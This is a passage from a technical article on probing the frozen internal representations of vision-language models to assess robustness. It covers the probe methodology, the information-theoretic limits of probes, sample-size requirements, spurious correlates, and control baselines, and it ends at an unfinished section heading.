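# Probing frozen representations to assess the robustness of multimodal models: what probe results can and cannot establish

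## What a probe is, how vision-language models are built, and what robustness means

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network while leaving the network's weights unchanged. Activations are the numbers a network computes on its way from input to output. If a probe can predict a property of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, from the activations at some point in the network, then those activations contain information about that property. Researchers first used probes on language representations and image classifiers, and now also use them on vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a text and write an answer.

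Much of this work concerns robustness, meaning whether a VLM that answers well on ordinary photographs still does so in fog, on a drawing, or on a picture that contradicts what its training text would lead one to expect. A wrong answer doesn't show where the failure began. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) list three possible causes. The model may never have extracted the relevant detail from the image, may have lost it on the way to the language part, or may have carried it through and then failed to use it. These faults need different repairs, and probes can start to distinguish them with little compute.

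### One image through the model

*LRCP* (2026), a paper on making large VLMs more efficient, notes that most current ones consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language decoder, in that order. *GroundAnything* (2026), which describes a model for locating things in images, gives enough specific sizes to trace a single image through the model.

The vision encoder cuts the image into as many as 4,096 patches and turns each one into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The vectors then pass through 27 layers of a transformer, a type of network that uses attention to let each vector take in information from the others. Each output vector, or visual token, still corresponds to a place in the image, though *ConvCue* (2026) points out that it may also carry context from elsewhere. For example, a token over a pedestrian's coat may also hold information about the road.

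Next, the projector merges the patches two by two, which leaves at most 1,024 visual tokens, and maps them to vectors that the language decoder accepts as input. The projector is usually the smallest part of the model. In *GroundAnything* it has 27 million parameters, compared with 401 million in the encoder and 3.6 billion in the decoder. Among the small models that Theodoridis and colleagues compared, the projector ranges from 12.6 million to 436 million parameters.

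The language decoder receives the visual tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence and generates its answer one token at a time. Usually, each position receives information only from earlier positions, and the activation at the last position of the prompt determines the first token of the answer. Information from the image must therefore reach that last position to affect the first token, and it often passes through the question's tokens on the way.

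A researcher can read activations after any layer of the encoder, at the projector's output, or after any layer of the decoder, where they can read either the visual tokens or the text tokens. Another useful place is after the decoder's final normalisation step. Only a linear map from activations to vocabulary scores follows that step, so information that a linear probe cannot find there can have little influence on the next word. Theodoridis and colleagues read activations at all of these places.

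Not every model fits the diagram. Qwen3-VL has several projectors, which pass features from layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of the encoder to the decoder, so image information reaches the decoder by several routes. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) describes another family, in which the decoder has extra cross-attention layers that attend directly to the visual features. Some recent models, such as Gemma 4 12B, have no separate vision encoder. According to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), they feed pixel patches straight to the language model, which must then learn the information about layout that a pretrained encoder would have supplied. These models have no encoder output to probe, so results about "the encoder" don't apply to them.

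### From activations to a score

The basic procedure has changed little since 2016.

1. Choose a property and collect images with labels for it. Theodoridis and colleagues rendered street scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, with and without a pedestrian, at distances from 5 to 50 metres.
2. Run the model on every image and store the activations at one layer. All the weights stay frozen. (Builders of VLMs also speak of freezing when they train the projector and hold the encoder and decoder fixed; in probing, nothing in the model changes.)
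3. Pool the activations, that is, reduce the many token vectors for each image to one vector.
4. Fit a regularised logistic regression that predicts the label from the pooled vector.
5. Score it on images that played no part in the fitting, and repeat for the next layer.

Pooling determines what a probe result can mean. Researchers pool representations because the full ones are so large. One layer of the *GroundAnything* encoder produces up to 4,096 × 1,024 numbers per image, which is about 4.2 million numbers, or some 17 megabytes at standard precision, and a study may cover dozens of layers and thousands of images. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, had the same problem with an early image classifier, where a single probe could take up gigabytes. They also worried that a probe with that many inputs could fit any set of training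 labels.

The simplest remedy is to average over all visual tokens. The average preserves much of the information about what is in the picture but loses where it is. This doesn't matter for detecting whether a pedestrian is present, but it does for detecting which way the pedestrian is walking, since that may be encoded only in the arrangement of several patches. A low score after averaging therefore supports only the conclusion that the individual patch vectors do not carry the direction in linear form. For such properties, Theodoridis and colleagues also averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and joined the two results into a vector twice as long. If someone has marked where an object is, one can also average only the tokens that cover it.

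In the decoder, researchers can also probe the last token alone, to test what information has reached the position that produces the answer. Theodoridis and colleagues joined the last token to the average of the visual tokens and trained one probe on both. This probe can detect information in either place, but a high score is not enough to determine whether the information had reached the last token or was still only in the visual tokens.

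Write $h$ for the pooled vector of one image and $z$ for its label. The probe is

$$p(z \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W\tilde{h} + b), \qquad \tilde{h} = \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over the training images, $W$ and $b$ are the weights and offsets that the probe learns, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Fitting means choosing $W$ and $b$ to make this quantity small:

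$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(z_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises low probability on the correct labels. The second, the regularisation, penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The problem is convex, so it has no poor local optima, and two researchers with the same activations and the same $\lambda$ should arrive at the same probe. Implementations vary; Theodoridis and colleagues, for example, trained with AdamW, an optimiser whose default settings include a mild form of the weight penalty, and chose the learning rate by accuracy on a separate validation set.

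Even a classifier as simple as a linear probe must be scored on held-out images. Suppose the pooled vector has 1,024 coordinates and the training set has 800 images, 400 per class. A linear probe can then fit almost any assignment of labels to those images perfectly, so its training accuracy is useless as evidence. The held-out images should also differ from the training images in any feature the probe might use instead of the property. For the pedestrian task, Theodoridis and colleagues trained on eight of the simulator's towns, validated on a ninth and tested on a tenth, so that recognising particular streets could not raise a probe's test score.

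Their test sets have only 50 images per class at each distance. They repeated the fitting ten times and found an average standard deviation of 0.02 in accuracy, but all ten runs used the same test images, so that figure leaves out the variation that comes from which images were sampled. With 100 test images and a true accuracy near 75%, that variation has a standard deviation of roughly four percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring layers deserve little weight.

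Is a given score high or low? Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, poses the question with an imaginary result of 87.8 and answers that it depends on the comparison. A probe's score is a joint product of the probe, the model, the data behind the model and the data behind the probe. The least demanding comparison is with guessing. Theodoridis and colleagues use chance-corrected accuracy,

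$$a' = \max\left(0,\ \frac{a_o - a_c}{1 - a_c}\right)$$

where $a_o$ is the observed accuracy and $a_c$ the accuracy of guessing. The result is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score, which puts tasks with different numbers of answers on one scale. Counting from zero to four pedestrians has a chance level of 20%, and a probe with 60% accuracy gets (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. On a yes-or-no task a probe needs 75% for the same 0.5.

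When classes are unequal, $a_c$ should be the share of the most common label. If nine images in ten show an empty road, a probe that always outputs "empty" is right 90% of the time without having learned anything. Because chance-corrected accuracy has a floor at zero, a probe that is right on only 20% of a balanced yes-or-no task scores 0, the same as random guessing, even though its answers are systematically reversed. This reversal can happen on altered images when the probe has relied on a spurious correlate, a feature that went with the label in its training data and now goes with the opposite one.

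We call a property decodable if a specified kind of probe, applied to a specified part of the model, predicts it better than an appropriate baseline. Guessing is often too weak a baseline because a probe can learn a task largely by itself. Control tasks measure how much a probe can learn this way by training it on arbitrary labels.

### Three senses of robustness

Robustness means that performance holds up under a stated change in the input, such as noise, fog, an unfamiliar city, or sketches in place of photographs. Such a difference between training and test data is called distribution shift. Even for a specified shift, the question "is the representation robust?" can mean three things.

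A robustness test can check whether a clean-trained probe, fitted on ordinary images, still works on shifted ones without retraining. It can also check whether a refitted probe, trained on shifted images, can still recover the property from other shifted images. A third option is to check whether the model's own answers stay correct on shifted images.

A probe trained on clear images, a probe refitted on foggy ones and the model's own decoder can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose one number in the pooled activation indicates whether a pedestrian is present. In clear weather it is close to −1 for empty roads and close to +1 for roads with a pedestrian, so a probe learns to put its threshold at 0. Now suppose fog adds 3 to that number whatever else is in the scene, which moves empty roads to about 2 and roads with a pedestrian to about 4. The clean-trained probe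 still uses a threshold of 0, so it outputs "pedestrian" for every foggy image and is right on half of them. A refitted probe moves the threshold to 3 and separates the two groups almost perfectly. The decoder uses neither threshold. Suppose that in fog it correctly answers "no" for every empty road but also wrongly answers "no" for six in ten of the roads with a pedestrian.

| Measurement (invented numbers) | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, fog | Chance-corrected, fog |
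|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained probe | 98% | 50% | 0 |
| Refitted probe | not applicable | 97% | 0.94 |
| Model's own answers | 96% | 70% | 0.40 |

A researcher who saw only the top row would conclude that fog had wiped out the information, while one who saw only the middle row would call the representation robust, even though both rows describe the same activations. The 70% can't be predicted from either row. Which row matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to run the probe alongside the model as a warning signal needs the clean-trained score, because labelled images of every future kind of fog won't be available.

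The clean-trained probe can also fail while the model's answers stay accurate, because the decoder has many non-linear layers that might cancel the offset that defeats the probe. Answers can also be accurate without the model using the image. If nine in ten of the foggy images had shown empty roads, a model that said "no" from habit would have scored 90%. Such a habit is called a language prior when it comes from text training, and it can be detected with a blind baseline, which is the score a system reaches without the image.

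Published results often answer only one of the three questions but can appear to answer more. Theodoridis and colleagues report that linear separability falls quickly as an object moves away from the camera. They refitted the probes at each distance, so the result shows that a linear probe has trouble at 50 metres even when it is trained on examples from that distance. It doesn't show whether a probe trained at 5 metres would transfer to 10. Pooling may also account for part of the fall, since a distant pedestrian covers very few patches and averaging over the whole picture, or half of it, dilutes them.

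### Early history

Probing arose in language research and computer vision at about the same time. Belinkov traces it to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio applied it to image classifiers, called their linear classifiers "probes", and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the time, their probes for the ImageNet object categories had an error rate of 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The error fell almost continuously in between, although training directly pushes only the final layer towards linear separability. They also found that a small digit-recognition network with random weights cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%, early evidence that a good score need not reflect anything the network has learned. Linear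 probes then became a standard way to rank vision encoders. Researchers extract features from ImageNet pictures, fit a probe, and treat higher accuracy as a sign of better features. Because this ranking uses ordinary photographs, a high place in it is by itself only weak evidence of how well an encoder handles shifted ones.

*Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic probing of models that combine vision and language. It studied UNITER and LXMERT, which predate the design with a projector and a language decoder. In these models, an object detector supplies image regions, typically 36, and transformer layers combine them with the words of a caption. Probes on the models' embeddings scored between 53% and 59% at deciding whether a phrase and a region referred to the same thing, with chance at 50%. They scored about 93% at naming the kind of thing, out of eight,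 with chance at 12.5%. For this second task, a text-only probe would have been a fairer comparison than random guessing, because the phrase "a woman" gives away the category "people" whatever the region contains. UNITER also directed more attention to words than to image regions, but attention is weak evidence that a model depends on an input. *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott, 2021) tested dependence more directly by removing input from one modality and measuring the model's predictions on the other. *Are Vision-Language Transformers Learning Multimodal Representations?* (Salin, Farah and colleagues, 2022) introduced probing datasets meant to leave less room for shortcuts such as guessing the category from the phrase. Farah's talk on the project, *Sondage des représentations Vision-Langage* (2021), lists two of the checks: pairs in which the image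 does not match the text, and reference scores from models that handle only text or only images. On these datasets, the models combined image and text for colour. For an object's position and size, they seemed to rely on regularities in the text, and fine-tuning on tasks that need both image and text did not reliably help.

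## What probe accuracy measures in theory

A probe's score depends on the probe, the model and the data, so judging how much of it comes from the model requires knowing what the probe could have achieved by itself. For a linear probe's score on its training images, this baseline can be calculated exactly, and it depends almost entirely on how many images there are and how many numbers describe each one.

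### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Take $p$ images, each represented by a vector of $N$ numbers, and two classes. There are $2^p$ ways to label the images. A linear probe can fit a labelling perfectly if some hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a straight line, has one class on each side. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings for which such a hyperplane exists, a result that most later authors cite from Cover's paper of 1965. For hyperplanes through the origin the number is

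$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{k}$$

The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. An offset adds one dimension to the probe, because it acts as a weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Suppose a hyperplane separates the existing points. If it can also pass exactly through the new point, then a tiny shift puts that point in either class, and the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. If no separating hyperplane passes through the new point, the old labelling gives rise to only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(p,N-1)$ labellings double, and

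$$C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1)$$

The sum above follows from working back to a single point, which has two labellings. For the four corners of a square, with an offset, $N$ is 3 and the count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. No straight line can separate the other two, which pair diagonally opposite corners.

For 200 images and activations with 1,024 coordinates, $N$ is 1,025 including the offset. The sum then includes every binomial coefficient for 199, so the count is $2^{200}$, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, which is the total number of possible labellings. Even if each image were labelled by a coin toss, some linear probe would have 100% training accuracy. On new images labelled by new coin tosses, that probe would be right half the time on average, so probes should be judged only by their accuracy on held-out images.

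Adding images reduces this freedom quite suddenly. When there are twice as many images as weights, a hyperplane can separate exactly half of all labellings, so Cover proposed two patterns per weight as the natural capacity of a linear classifier. With 1,025 weights, this halfway point is 2,050 images. More than 99.9% of labellings are still separable at 1,900 images, but fewer than 0.1% are at 2,200. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, the halfway point is about 8,200 images, which is more than many probing studies have.

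These numbers apply to a linear probe with no penalty on its weights. Real activations are also harder to separate than points in general position. For example, a probe can separate two nearly identical video frames with opposite labels only if its weights are very large, which regularisation discourages.

Cover also asked how far the training images determine the label of a new one. A new point is ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both fit the training data put it in different classes. With 200 images in 1,024 dimensions, every new image in general position is ambiguous. For random labels and many dimensions, Cover's formulas imply that about a third of new points are still ambiguous at four training images per weight, and a tenth at eleven. Patterns of one class tend to lie close together, and training tends to place the boundary midway between the classes. Both help in practice, but Cover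 left them out. So if a probe fitted on 200 images is right on 95% of new ones, the reason is how the classes are arranged in the activations, together with a training rule that suits that arrangement.

### How many images a study needs

Held-out accuracy is an estimate, and most probing studies compare two such estimates, for example from two layers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found that datasets in language probing ranged from a few hundred examples to more than 100,000, with no accepted way to choose a size. They suggest a pilot study in which the researcher runs both probes on a small dataset, notes the difference in score, and looks for the number of training examples at which a bound on the estimation error falls to half that difference. If the pilot shows a gap of only half a point, there may be no real difference, and repeated pilots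 on other subsamples are a better use of effort than one large dataset.

Worst-case bounds such as this one explain why more data helps, but they are impractical for planning a study. This bound depends on the number of distinct probes that a computer can store. In their worked example, Zhu and colleagues give this number as $2^{32} \times (D+1)$ for $D$ coordinates and an offset, but $D+1$ weights of 32 bits each allow $2^{32(D+1)}$ probes. With the larger number, the bound requires about 18 million training images for a margin of five points in 1,024 dimensions. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) gives a related bound on the training accuracy a probe can reach when the model contains no information about the labels. The excess over guessing shrinks with $\sqrt{P/n}$, where $P$ is the probe's capacity in bits and $n$ is the number of examples. At 32 bits per weight, reducing that term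 to 0.1 takes 3.3 million images.

The power analysis in the same work by Zhu and colleagues is more practical. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists, and they ask for at least 0.8. When two probes classify the same test images, only the images on which exactly one of them is right bear on the comparison. McNemar's test uses

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_{01}-n_{10})^2}{n_{01}+n_{10}}$$

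where $n_{01}$ counts the images that only the second probe gets right and $n_{10}$ those that only the first does. Suppose that on 100 images these are 10 and 6, a difference of four points in accuracy. Then $\chi^2$ is 1, well short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 400 images and the same proportions it is 4, which just passes, and a power of 0.8 takes about 800 images. The 100-image test sets of Theodoridis and colleagues are much too small for that. In their own case studies, Zhu and colleagues found that the dataset sizes they recommended always gave a power above 0.8. That finding is empirical and survives the miscount.

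Subtracting an estimated baseline from a probe's score adds uncertainty, because the baseline has its own error. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used probes to look for signs that language models had seen benchmark questions during training, and subtracted an estimated baseline from each score. The p-value of one result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for the uncertainty in the baseline.

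### Total information and the data-processing inequality

With enough images, then, a good held-out score shows that the activations carry information about the label. Information theory gives that phrase an exact meaning, though not a very useful one for studying models. The mutual information between a label $Z$ and a representation $h$ is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(Z \mid h)$ the uncertainty that remains once $h$ is known. For a yes-or-no label with equal classes, $H(Z)$ is one bit.

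The data-processing inequality states that no computation on $X$ can increase its information about $Z$:

$$I(Z; f(X)) \le I(Z;X)$$

A frozen model with a fixed prompt computes its activations from the image alone, so no layer can contain more information about pedestrians than the pixels do. If thick fog has hidden a pedestrian in the image, the activations cannot restore that information, and a refitted probe's lower score in fog may be due to the image rather than the model.

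*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) assumes that BERT, a language model from 2018, gives every sentence a different set of vectors. There are only countably many sentences and the vectors are continuous, so an exact coincidence is very unlikely. If every input has its own representation, a powerful enough probe could recover the input from the representation, so the two contain exactly the same information. In exact arithmetic, the argument also applies to digital images, even when an image's visual tokens are averaged or the network has random weights. An unlimited probe with unlimited data would get the best score that the pixels allow from all of these representations. Its score would depend only on the images and labels, so it would be useless for comparing models.

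Real probes are limited, and for them Pimentel and colleagues give a bound. If $H_q(Z \mid h)$ is the average held-out loss of a probe $q$ in bits, then

$$I(Z;h) \ge H(Z) - H_q(Z \mid h)$$

A linear probe with a loss of 0.4 bits on a balanced yes-or-no task shows that the representation contains at least 0.6 bits of information about the label. If a neural network reaches a loss of 0.25 bits on the same activations, the lower bound rises to 0.75 bits, but neither probe gives an upper bound.

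Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural-network probes for each estimate and kept the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence, on predicting parts of speech in eleven languages. In English, uncertainty about the part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish, BERT did worse, leaving 0.36 bits compared with fastText's 0.23. By the inequality, that should be impossible under their assumption, because anyone who knows the BERT vector could in theory work out the word and look up its fastText vector. The probes failed to learn this from the available data, which shows that even very strong probes measure how easy the information is to extract.

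### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this limit into the definition. They choose a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any member of the set can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[h](Z)\right]$$

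The usable information is the improvement over the best member of the set that ignores the representation:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. When $\mathcal{V}$ is restricted, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it.

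The same thing can happen with street scenes. Suppose one coordinate is +1 if a pedestrian is to the right of the car and −1 if to the left, and another is +1 if the pedestrian is walking right and −1 if walking left. The pedestrian is moving into the car's path when the two signs differ. The two coordinates therefore determine the answer, and if all four combinations are equally common, the mutual information is one bit. But the combinations form the corners of a square in which diagonally opposite corners have the same answer, so the best linear probe under this loss outputs 50% for every image and the linearly usable information is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two coordinates, a linear probe can read the answer from the product, and the linearly usable information rises to one bit.

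This explains why Alain and Bengio found that linear probes on an image classifier improved almost continuously with depth, even though total information can never increase from one layer to the next. The layers were making category information easier for a linear probe to extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also uses a conditional version, which measures what a representation adds beyond some other variable. In a VLM, that variable could be the text of the question, and the conditional version would then measure what the visual tokens add to it.

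Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimation error is at most the sum of two terms. The first measures how well the allowed predictors can fit random labels, and the second shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples. The first term connects this result to Cover's count. It is as large as it can be for unrestricted linear probes with 200 images in 1,024 dimensions, but limiting the size of the weights reduces it.

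### How much effort a score takes

Two representations can give the same final accuracy even if one needs far more data or a far more complicated probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both accuracy and effort with one number. In its setup, Alice has the representations and labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because Alice needs few bits for labels that the probe already predicts. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

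In the online version of the code, Alice sends a first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ classes and blocks ending at $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$, the total length is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

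where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. Here is an invented case with 200 images and a yes-or-no label:

| Images | Loss per image, model A | Bits, model A | Loss per image, model B | Bits, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 1.0 | 25 | 1.0 | 25 |
| 26–50 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 0.9 | 22.5 |
| 51–100 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.6 | 30 |
| 101–200 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
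| Total | | 52.5 | | 87.5 |

Both probes end up equally good, but the property is much easier to learn from model A's activations. Without any probe, encoding the labels would take 200 bits.

A variational version charges for the weights directly. It replaces them with a probability distribution $\beta$, compares that with a prior $\alpha$ fixed in advance, and adds the difference to the expected loss:

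$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(z_i \mid h_i)$$

Weights that need little precision cost little to send.

Voita and Titov compared accuracy with code length on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using about 950,000 words and 45 part-of-speech tags. As a control task, they also gave each distinct word an arbitrary tag. On the model's word embeddings, which don't yet include context, accuracy was 93.7% for the real tags and 96.3% for the arbitrary ones, so accuracy alone suggests that the embeddings encode the arbitrary tags better. The variational code was shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits against 267. Across ten probe settings, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order eight times and code length never did. The ranking of layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed. With one seed, the first layer scored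 97.48% and the second 97.31%, but with another they scored 97.38% and 97.48%.

Researchers have reported such code lengths less often than accuracy, although the online version only requires training a standard probe several times on growing subsets of the data. Code length would be informative for corrupted images, because a probe refitted on foggy images might recover its full accuracy but need ten times as many images to do so, and final accuracy alone would not show this. Code length also depends on the type of probe and on how the data are divided into blocks, so only lengths computed with the same procedure are comparable.

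### Simple probes or strong ones

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some prefer simple probes because a complex one may compute the property itself, from information that the model never combines. Belinkov cites early work that preferred linear probes because a complex classifier might infer features that the network doesn't use. Pimentel and colleagues reply that information theory doesn't distinguish learning the task from a representation from finding the task's structure in it, so the best-performing probe gives the best estimate. They argue that a weak probe only increases the risk of underestimating what the model encodes.

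That reply, as advice for studying models, conflicts with Pimentel and colleagues' own theorem, which implies that the closer a probe comes to the ideal, the less its score depends on the representation. They accept this and recommend that future work study ease of extraction, which they leave undefined. Belinkov recounts that another paper by Pimentel from the same year recommends reporting accuracy for a range of probe complexities. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also says to interpret accuracy together with complexity.

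The choice between a linear and a non-linear probe often makes little difference to how models rank. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) compared the text-only model LLaMA2-7B with the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B on text about viewpoint changes. Non-linear probes raised accuracy for both, but the VLM stayed ahead, and its accuracy still rose up to layer 20 and fell from layer 21 to layer 28. Belinkov mentions similar cases in language research, but adds that rankings can flip when researchers correct for what the probe itself learns.

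The best guide to how complex a probe should be is probably the part of the model that takes the activations as input. After the decoder's final normalisation, that part is a linear map, so a non-linear probe would overstate what information can reach the answer. The vision encoder's output goes through a projector and dozens of non-linear layers. A linear probe there can easily miss information the decoder can use, so a small neural network, tested on properly held-out data, is a reasonable second measurement.

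### Probes that read a correlated feature

All these measures rest on the assumption that a probe predicts the label from the intended property. Suppose that most training images with pedestrians show city streets. A probe could then score well by detecting buildings. It would classify many held-out images correctly, its usable information would be high, and its code length might even be short, because buildings are easy to detect. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that people who choose the target concept themselves are prone to confirmation bias and may assume too readily that the probe has found it. Braun likewise argues that any probe trained to separate two sets of inputs will use whatever separates them. In Braun's audits of language models, an estimated baseline for surface differences between the inputs varied by up to 29.1 percentage points from layer to layer, so even a curve with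 a clear peak can come from the wrong feature.

A probe can rely on features other than the concept it is meant to detect, even when that concept is easy to read, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assume ideal conditions, in which separate coordinates encode the concept and everything else, and the concept's own coordinates suffice for 100% accuracy. They consider a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. Logistic regression without a weight penalty approaches the same boundary on separable data if training continues long enough. If the other coordinates happen to correctly separate the training points closest to the concept-only boundary, the max-margin probe will give those coordinates some weight. A small weight on them tilts the boundary away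 from the closest points, and the remaining points are far enough away that the tilt doesn't reduce the margin.

An invented example with two coordinates shows how large the effect can be. Let $o$ measure evidence for a pedestrian, and let $s$ measure the background, with positive values for city and negative values for countryside. The training set contains equal numbers of the first four kinds of image in this table.

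| Image | $o$ | $s$ | Pedestrian? | Probe output, $4o + 3s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant pedestrian, city | +1 | +2 | yes | +10 |
| Near pedestrian, countryside | +4 | −2 | yes | +10 |
| Roadside post, countryside | −1 | −2 | no | −10 |
| Empty road, city | −4 | +2 | no | −10 |
| Distant pedestrian, countryside (not in training) | +1 | −2 | yes | −2 |
| Roadside post, city (not in training) | −1 | +2 | no | +2 |

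The sign of $o$ alone gives the right answer for every image, but that rule leaves the distant pedestrians and the posts only 1 unit from the boundary. The max-margin probe is $4o + 3s$, which puts all four kinds of training image at a distance of 10/5 = 2. Its accuracy is 100% on the training images and on any held-out images of the same four kinds, but it misclassifies every distant pedestrian in the countryside and every post in the city.

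Across this training set as a whole, the background is uncorrelated with the label, since half the city images contain a pedestrian and so do half the countryside images. The correlation exists only among the difficult images, so a researcher who only balanced labels against backgrounds would have missed it. If the test images come from a new region with more distant pedestrians in the countryside, the clean-trained probe will fail, and the failure will look like a loss of object information even though $o$ still separates the classes perfectly.

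Kumar and colleagues prove only that the weight on the other feature is not zero; its size depends on the data and on how the probe is fitted. With a very strong weight penalty, the probe in the example would rely almost entirely on $o$, because the fit would follow the difference between the class averages, and the average background is the same for both classes. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) proposes rescaling the activations and removing the correlations between coordinates before fitting. It reports substantial gains on several benchmarks, both with whitening alone and when it is combined with retraining a model's last layer on balanced data. Whitening does not always help, since the max-margin probe in the example is $4o + 3s$ with or without it.

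To measure the problem, Kumar and colleagues define a spuriousness score. They take the images on which the correlated feature points to the wrong label and compare the probe's accuracy there with that of a clean probe, one that doesn't use the feature:

$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(S_{\min})}{\mathrm{Acc}^{*}(S_{\min})}\,\right|$$

In the example, such images are the near and distant pedestrians in the countryside and the empty roads and posts in the city. With equal numbers of each, the probe classifies half of them correctly and the sign of $o$ classifies all of them correctly, so the score is 0.5. On real data, the clean accuracy is estimated by training a comparison probe on examples that all share one value of the correlated feature, such as city images only.

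Kumar and colleagues used text to test methods that find a concept with a probe and then delete it from the representation. On synthetic sentences, they trained a classifier to detect number words while making sure that it didn't use sentence length. Deleting what the probes had identified as length should not have affected this classifier, but its accuracy eventually fell to 50%, and fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated in the probe's data. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the same procedure reduced a classifier's accuracy to chance at every level of correlation they tried except zero. The probes had mixed the two features, so the procedure deleted both. They point out that anyone who took the drop in accuracy as proof that the classifier had relied on length would have been wrong.

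### What a low score shows

Early probing papers, including several that Belinkov quotes, often took low accuracy to mean that the representation did not encode the property, or did not encode it in a useful way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives two possible explanations for a low score, that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough. The second is common. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes work in which non-linear probes recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. In the example of the pedestrian's path, a linear probe finds nothing, although the product of two coordinates gives the full answer.

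A low score can also have causes unrelated to the type of probe. The information may be in tokens that the researcher didn't read, or averaging may have blurred it. The training set may be too small, in which case accuracy will still be rising as the researcher adds images. The probe may have learned to rely on the background, which is misleading in the test images. A low score therefore shows only that this probe, trained on these images, failed at this place in the model.

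We can test each of these explanations separately, for example with a stronger probe, more images, other tokens, or separate scores for each background. For corrupted images, we can also compare the probe with an upper bound. Belinkov describes two kinds that researchers have used: human performance on the task, and the performance of a model trained specifically for the task and not restricted to frozen activations. If people can't find the pedestrian in the foggy picture either, we can't conclude anything about the VLM from the probe's failure.

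## Controls that test the probe rather than the model

A high score can also mislead, because the probe may have memorised which items go with which label, used the background instead of the object, or inferred the answer from the wording of the question. Each control tests only some of these explanations.

| Control | Explanation it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary labels that recur in the test set | The probe memorised a label for each word or scene | Features that go with the real labels |
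| Untrained model | The input and the architecture suffice without training | Misleading features that only a trained model makes easy to read |
| Blank or mismatched image | The prompt gives the answer away | Clues inside the image, such as the background |
| Blind baseline | The question or the label frequencies suffice | The same clues inside the image |
| Classifier on surface features | Brightness, colour or wording suffices | Surface features that this classifier can't use |
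| Splits that keep related images together | The probe recognised a scene from its training data | Features that go with the label in every scene |

### Arbitrary labels for words

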